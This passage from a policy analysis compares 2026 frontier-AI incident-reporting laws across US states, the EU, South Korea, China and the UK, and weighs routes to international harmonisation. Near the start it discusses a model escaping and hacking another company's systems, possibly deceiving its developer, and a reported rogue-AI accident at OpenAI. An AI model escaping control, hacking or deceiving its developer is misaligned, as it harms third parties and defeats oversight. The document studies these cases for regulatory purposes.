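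So the developer may well have no duty to report, even if the break-in had cost the other company $900 million. If the model had instead disrupted a hospital's computers and one patient had been injured as a result, the developer would have had to report it.

OpenAI's Hugging Face accident of July 2026 was much like this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the accident. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's main proponent, called the omission a mistake, but legislators had made it deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

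The state might still learn of the escape in other ways. The developer must send the emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If the developer has committed in its own framework to reporting escapes, failing to report one is a violation. An employee who works on these risks could go to the attorney general, with legal protection against retaliation, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

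**New York and Illinois** both copied California's four categories, so they have the same gap. If the model did deceive its developer, both states require the report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4, assuming staff understood the facts on Monday morning. In California the deadline would be February 16. New York's report goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires one report to its emergency management agency and another to its attorney general.

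New York's act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. An unreleased model built and tested entirely in California might fall outside it, unless the system the model broke into was in New York and a court decided that the model had been "operating" there. The Illinois reporting duty has no such territorial limit.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving their model, so the first report would be due by Saturday, February 6. The developer would then update it at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that had not signed the code would be bound only by the Act's requirement to report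 "without undue delay".

It is also unclear here whether the developer must report, because the model is unreleased. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the code expects developers to manage risk from that point on, so a signatory would be wise to report. If the same accident had involved a model already on sale in Europe, the argument for not reporting it would be very weak.

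**South Korea.** The AI Basic Act requires a covered developer to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to give the science ministry the results of its risk management. The act sets no deadline for reporting an incident. When it took effect, officials said no model yet met all the criteria for these duties, and it is unclear whether this model would. If the hacked company were a Korean online service, a separate law would give it 24 hours to report the intrusion.

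**China.** The generative AI rules do not cover an unreleased model that the public cannot use, but general cybersecurity rules might. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report incidents above a certain level of seriousness within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. Damage of $2 million would probably be serious enough to require a report. The duty most clearly applies to the company whose system the model entered. It is unclear whether the developer must also report, as the operator of the network from which the model escaped.

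**In the UK**, no AI law requires a report. The developer might tell the AI Security Institute voluntarily. If the files contained personal data, the hacked company might have to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours.

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public promptly about an incident. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will instead release anonymised annual totals, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The EU also treats the reports as confidential. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as an unfixed vulnerability, but a competitor could not learn from an annual total that its own test environment shares a reported weakness.

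### The first year in California

California has had a frontier statute of the American kind the longest, but its experience has so far produced little public evidence. Developers and members of the public can file confidential reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the hacked company in the example could report the escape even if the developer did not. The state's first totals should make it clearer how often people have used the portal.

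The Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, published in November 2026, is therefore more a guide to carrying out SB 53 than a measurement of its effects. It treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face accident. Some of the people who worked on the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

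The accident changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom's September order on AI safety revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But an executive order can't rewrite a statutory definition, so the gap will remain until the legislature amends SB 53.

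### EU enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

For the first year of the EU's safety duties, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It told companies that had signed the code it would assume they were acting in good faith if they did not fully comply that year, and would help them improve. Its full powers over general-purpose models started on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

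The Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it can impose a fine. That made a penalty within the first four months unlikely, so it is too early to tell whether the EU's much larger fines make developers more careful. Requests from the AI Office for changes to a framework or a model report would be a more useful early sign, but these mostly happen in private.

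The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The separate duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models, kept their timetable. The part of the Commission's original proposal that mattered most to frontier developers was a plan to have the AI Office, instead of 27 national authorities, oversee AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

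### How much the rules have in common

Lawyers disagree about whether the American laws already amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as "another unique state standard". Each is partly right, because the frameworks and release reports are nearly interchangeable but the deadlines, filings and audits differ.

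A company could meet most of the American requirements by following the strictest version of each: New York's level of detail, the 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audit. It would still have to file two disclosure statements and report separately to each state, because no state accepts a report made to another. The duplication is modest, since the states ask for much the same facts about an incident, and a report prepared for Illinois would need few changes for California. Each law lets officials recognise an equivalent federal rule, though Illinois would require that rule to include audits.

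A developer cannot comply in both the US and the EU just by following the stricter set of rules, because neither is stricter throughout. The EU's code lets a developer publish a summary of its framework, but California requires the framework itself, with limited redactions. A developer that satisfies all three states may still fall short in the EU, because it may never have assessed large-scale manipulation or prepared a summary of its training data. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have counted a developer's agreement to follow EU safety requirements as compliance with its own. It would also have shielded such developers from liability for many catastrophes, so it was not a neutral attempt to reduce paperwork.

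CSIS finds four measures that recur across American and international rules: a safety framework, some publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Protection of model weights is nearly as common. The US states and the EU share this common core, and South Korea shares the assessment and mitigation. China's binding rules for public AI services have a different focus, and a developer that met every EU and California requirement would still have to start from scratch on China's content tests.

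The core lacks an agreed danger level, which each developer still sets for itself. Copying has spread the weak parts of the rules along with the useful ones. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which made things easier for developers but also meant that an escape like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported in three states instead of one.

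## How countries could reach a common standard

If British testers find that a frontier model helps novices make a pathogen, the model is just as dangerous in Japan, but Japanese officials have no duty to act on the result. Harmonisation, which means making several countries' rules the same or at least compatible, could close that gap. The six main routes to it differ mostly in how much control each government gives up.

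### Matching laws and mutual recognition

Countries can pass similar laws, as the US states of New York and Illinois did after California. Each legislature keeps full control, and no international agreement is needed. A company can then write one document for several governments, but the laws may diverge as soon as one legislature amends its own. Companies may also face more tests, because each country can require its own.

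Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own. Japan could accept British test data but decide for itself whether the results were good enough. Or it could accept the British decision, so that a model approved in Britain could be sold in Japan. Accepting the decision requires far more trust, because Japan would repeat any mistake Britain made. Both versions require competent testers, legal authority to rely on a foreign agency, and a way to check that agency's work. Hardly any governments approve frontier models yet, so there are few decisions to recognise.

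### International technical standards and trade law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards that any country can cite in its laws. The two bodies have a joint committee on AI, and both the US and China are members. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Developing a standard often takes about three years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos.

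The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a developer could follow it and still release a model that helps novices make a pathogen.

Trade law gives international standards extra weight. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that regulate products have to:

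- treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones;
- restrict trade no more than they need to for a legitimate purpose, such as safety or national security;
- base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate;
- notify other members of draft rules that depart from such standards and could significantly affect trade, and consider their comments;
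- consider accepting foreign rules as equivalent, and accept foreign test results where possible if they trust the testers.

Under WTO rules, a safety rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that such a standard has to come from a body open to all WTO members. A standard written by a few allies, or by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would not qualify, however good it was.

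The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, for which WTO rules on technical standards are weaker. The EU still notified the WTO of its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021. Governments can also invoke national security, and the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the result by appealing. Trade law is therefore more likely to make governments consult each other than to make them agree on a common standard.

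### Rules that spread from one large market

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies around the world follow EU rules that their own governments never adopted. Bradford lists five conditions for the effect: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is impractical to make in separate versions.

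Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. Once a developer has secured a model's weights or run a biological trial to comply with EU rules, the work protects users of that model everywhere. But developers can much more easily treat markets differently when they release a model. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable, and it released them elsewhere.

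European rules could therefore improve how developers prepare their models worldwide, but an EU order to withdraw a dangerous model might leave it on sale in every other market. A pathogen made abroad with that model could still reach Europe.

### Groups that trade access for compliance

Sam Altman's proposal would make access to the best models a reward for following the rules. After G7 leaders met the heads of the main AI companies in June 2026, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. The forum would set standards, analyse risks and offer the technology "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted by Lehane.

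Axios calls this an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept the agency's inspections, and the treaty promises them help with civilian nuclear technology.

The forum's leverage would depend on what countries could get without joining. Suppose its members' models would add $10 billion a year to a country's economy, and a free Chinese model would add $8 billion (both figures are invented). Staying outside would cost the country $2 billion a year, so it would have little economic reason to accept rules that cost more. The bargain would work best while the leading closed models are well ahead of the free ones, and with countries that badly need the strongest cyber defences. Members would also have to believe that Washington would not cut them off if they complied.

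Hassabis would also start in the United States, but without this bargain. The American standards body would give other countries a "strong starting point" for shared standards, and he hopes they would then reach a consensus. Because the body's tests could eventually apply to every frontier model on the US market, foreign developers might adopt them much as companies adopt European rules. He does not explain how other governments would get a say in the tests.

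### A treaty and the statements of 2026

Of the six routes, only a treaty could give an international body the legal power to inspect developers or stop a release. Governments would have to agree on a danger level, on inspectors and on what happens to a country that cheats. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to consent.

In September, a group of leaders took a small step toward a common standard by signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On September 21, the signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, the number of countries had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

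The signatories called for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. But they listed mandatory testing among the things companies should do, so no government promised to legislate for it. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, which is a much weaker power than stopping a release. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) points out that neither the US nor China, home to most frontier developers, signed.

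On September 23 Altman told the UN Security Council that countries needed common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping humans in control, so they could compare evidence and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman also considered any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether 10 percent or 0.1 percent. No developer could meet that requirement if it were taken literally, because no test can show that a risk is zero.

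Other speakers asked for less. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating models and verifying compliance. Pandey's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) reports that Britain backed global standards, but the US opposed new international governance structures.

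China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Later that month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement committed China to accepting foreign tests. Still, if Chinese standards covered a model's development, other countries could compare them with their own rules, which they mostly cannot do with China's current content tests.

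Nine governments and nine companies made more detailed commitments in Paris on November 9. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The developers also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. The signatories include Britain, France, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google, Meta or xAI.

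*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration for having no means of enforcement. That is a fair criticism of the promises about shutdowns and outside evaluation, but it matters less for a shared reporting format, which government testers can adopt without the threat of fines.

### The international testing network

The Paris signatories want to build on a network that government testing institutes formed in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no authority over developers and has mainly compared test methods.

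American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which complicates any agreement to accept another country's scores.

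In the second exercise, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get round safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with the AI model that graded the answers. A country whose citizens mostly speak Telugu would therefore have good reason not to rely on an English test alone.

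The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or hack. The participants focused on how to run such tests, because the methods were too new to support firm conclusions about the models.

The first two exercises used models with public weights, which any institute can download. Joint tests of closed models before release have mostly involved only the British and American institutes. In December 2024 they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the next best model tested. The evaluation showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model, but it depended on the consent of OpenAI and the US government. The US government's consent became less certain in 2026.

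### US restrictions on foreign testers

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls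 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic mentions no exception for foreign government testers in its account of the order, so the institute presumably lost access along with everyone else, just when a second opinion on the alleged weakness would have been most useful.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, which a senior official said was meant to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted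 a model to the institute. In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A foreign government can't build a binding rule on access that Washington may withdraw at any time. If Britain required its own test before release and the US stopped a developer from submitting a model, the developer could not legally sell that model in Britain. Washington has a reasonable case for letting American defenders fix their systems before more people learn what a model can do. But a recognition agreement would still need a firm promise of access, perhaps through a secure American facility where foreign testers could work.

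### Secrecy, legal differences and distrust

Some tests are too sensitive to share widely. The US classifies the hacking tests it uses under the June executive order. It might show them to Britain, a close intelligence partner, but probably not to every member of the testing network. Other governments would then receive a verdict they couldn't check. For biology, countries could share the design of a trial that uses a harmless organism and keep secret the list of steps that make a real weapon difficult to build.

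Even if Europe and California used identical tests, the legal consequences of a bad result would differ. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. In California, the same result would matter mainly if the developer had broken its own safety framework or misled the public. American rules on what companies must publish can also face free speech challenges that European ones do not.

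China and the US each have reason to fear that the other would use inspections to learn about its models or slow their development. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui criticise Amodei's June essay for tying technical standards to ideology through a coalition of democracies. They also see the proposal as an attempt to win favour with the Trump administration. Their reading of Amodei's motives is debatable, but China would have little reason to adopt a standard whose supporters presented it as a way to keep democracies ahead.

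Narrower agreements are possible. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It required no inspections, and neither country probably had to give up anything it wanted. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would resemble that agreement, and both countries already belong to a treaty that bans the weapons themselves. Verifying that a developer's safeguards work would be much more intrusive.

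Unlike restricted models, open-weight models can be downloaded in every country once one country allows their release, so the most permissive government in effect decides for everyone. The signatories in Paris acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from such models but did not agree on a limit. Open weights also make testing easier, because a government can examine them without anyone's permission. CAISI tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025.

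### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's work for decades without giving up the right to refuse. Under an agreement between the US and the EU that took effect in 2011, a new Boeing design goes through four main steps:

1. The FAA certifies the design under American rules.
2. Boeing asks the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to validate the certificate.
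3. EASA accepts most of the FAA's findings and concentrates on new or unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ.
4. If it is satisfied, EASA issues its own certificate.

For an Airbus, the agencies swap roles. Each accepts many of the other's simpler approvals, such as those for some replacement parts, without further technical review. Each agency also checks the other's competence, and either can act alone in an emergency.

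The 737 MAX crashes severely strained this arrangement. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash. EASA followed on March 12, and the FAA, which had certified the design, only on March 13. EASA then declined to rely on the FAA's review of Boeing's repairs and carried out its own, including test flights.

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020 and EASA ten weeks later. Their conditions differed slightly. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, because the noise and vibration could distract them. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. EASA also began to examine later Boeing designs more closely, but the agreement remained in force.

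Mutual recognition of aircraft approvals between the US and Europe survived partly because each side needed the other. Europe wants American approval for Airbus as much as the US wants European approval for Boeing. The two agencies had also spent decades aligning their technical rules, so they usually agreed on what a test was meant to show. Frontier AI doesn't yet have this mutual need or these shared rules. Most leading developers outside China are American, so the US would gain little from European recognition of its tests if Europe had no power to keep models out. The EU has leverage because it can restrict or withdraw a model, but Britain has no equivalent power.

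### The attempt to merge accounting standards

Accounting rule-makers tried to go further than mutual recognition and produce a single set of rules. In 2002 the American and international accounting boards agreed at Norwalk, Connecticut, to make their standards fully compatible as soon as practicable. The EU required its listed companies to use international standards from 2005, which gave the project a large market. In 2009 G20 leaders asked the boards to finish by June 2011.

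The boards had some successes, including nearly identical rules, published in 2014, on when a company may count revenue from a sale. But they failed to agree on how banks should prepare for bad loans. Suppose a bank makes $100 million of new loans and expects to lose $1 million through defaults in the first year and $4 million over the life of the loans. The international rule requires the bank to set aside $1 million initially, while the American rule requires all $4 million.

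The international and American accounting boards both accepted that banks should recognise expected losses earlier. But the international board thought that recording all expected losses on the first day would misrepresent a loan whose interest rate already covered the risk. The American board preferred a simpler rule that produced larger reserves. Countries that agreed on how to measure biological risk could similarly disagree on how much risk is acceptable.

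National law and politics were also obstacles. American tax law lets companies use a method of valuing inventory that often lowers their taxes, but only if they also use it in their accounts. International standards ban that method. During the 2008 financial crisis, European politicians pressed the international board into a hurried change that let banks avoid reporting some losses, which gave Americans reason to doubt the board's independence.

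The SEC proposed a plan that could have moved American companies to international accounting standards from 2014. Its staff's final report, published in 2012, raised concerns about the cost to companies and the international board's funding. The report did not recommend the switch, and the SEC never ordered it.

By then the SEC had removed much of the pressure for a merger. Since 2007 it had let foreign companies that used international standards sell shares in the US without recalculating their results under American rules, which eliminated one of the main costs of having two systems. Mutual recognition can therefore become a permanent substitute for a common standard. For frontier AI, that would be acceptable if both sets of tests were strong, but if one were weak, mutual recognition could leave it in place for years.

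### What countries could share first

The easiest first step is for governments to agree on common definitions, which they could do without changing any law. If "novice" means someone with no laboratory training in one country and a biology graduate in another, the two countries' test results aren't comparable.

A common incident form would also need little legal change. It could record which model was involved, when staff discovered the problem, what the model did and who might be exposed to the same weakness. California could keep its 15-day deadline and Illinois its 72-hour one, and a developer could send the same form to both states. Governments would have to agree on which details to share with each other, because an incident report may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed.

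Shared test methods would take more work but could make some tests affordable. The hypothetical biological trial in the discussion of pass marks needed nearly 700 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 10 to 15 percent. Five countries could each recruit 140 people per group and combine the results, if they used the same tasks, the same model version and the same rules for choosing participants. Each country would get evidence that it might not pay for alone. They would also need access to the model, so the developer's government would have to cooperate.

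Pass marks are harder to share because they involve a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose the combined trial showed that a model made novices 1.4 times as successful. A country with a limit of 1.5 would allow the model, and one with a limit of 1.25 would not. If the model were hosted, both countries could enforce their decisions within their own borders, though neither could keep out a pathogen made abroad. If it were open-weight, the stricter country's decision would have very little effect once the weights were public. Countries therefore have the strongest reason to agree on a pass mark for open-weight models, but they also disagree most about the benefits of releasing those models.

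The power to stop a release is the hardest to share, because a government would have to let other countries block a product from one of its most valuable companies. A more realistic agreement would require any regulator that restricts a model to tell the others within a day and show them its evidence. Each would then decide for itself whether to act. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX in much this way. China, the EU and the US all acted within three days of the second crash, although none could order the others to do so.
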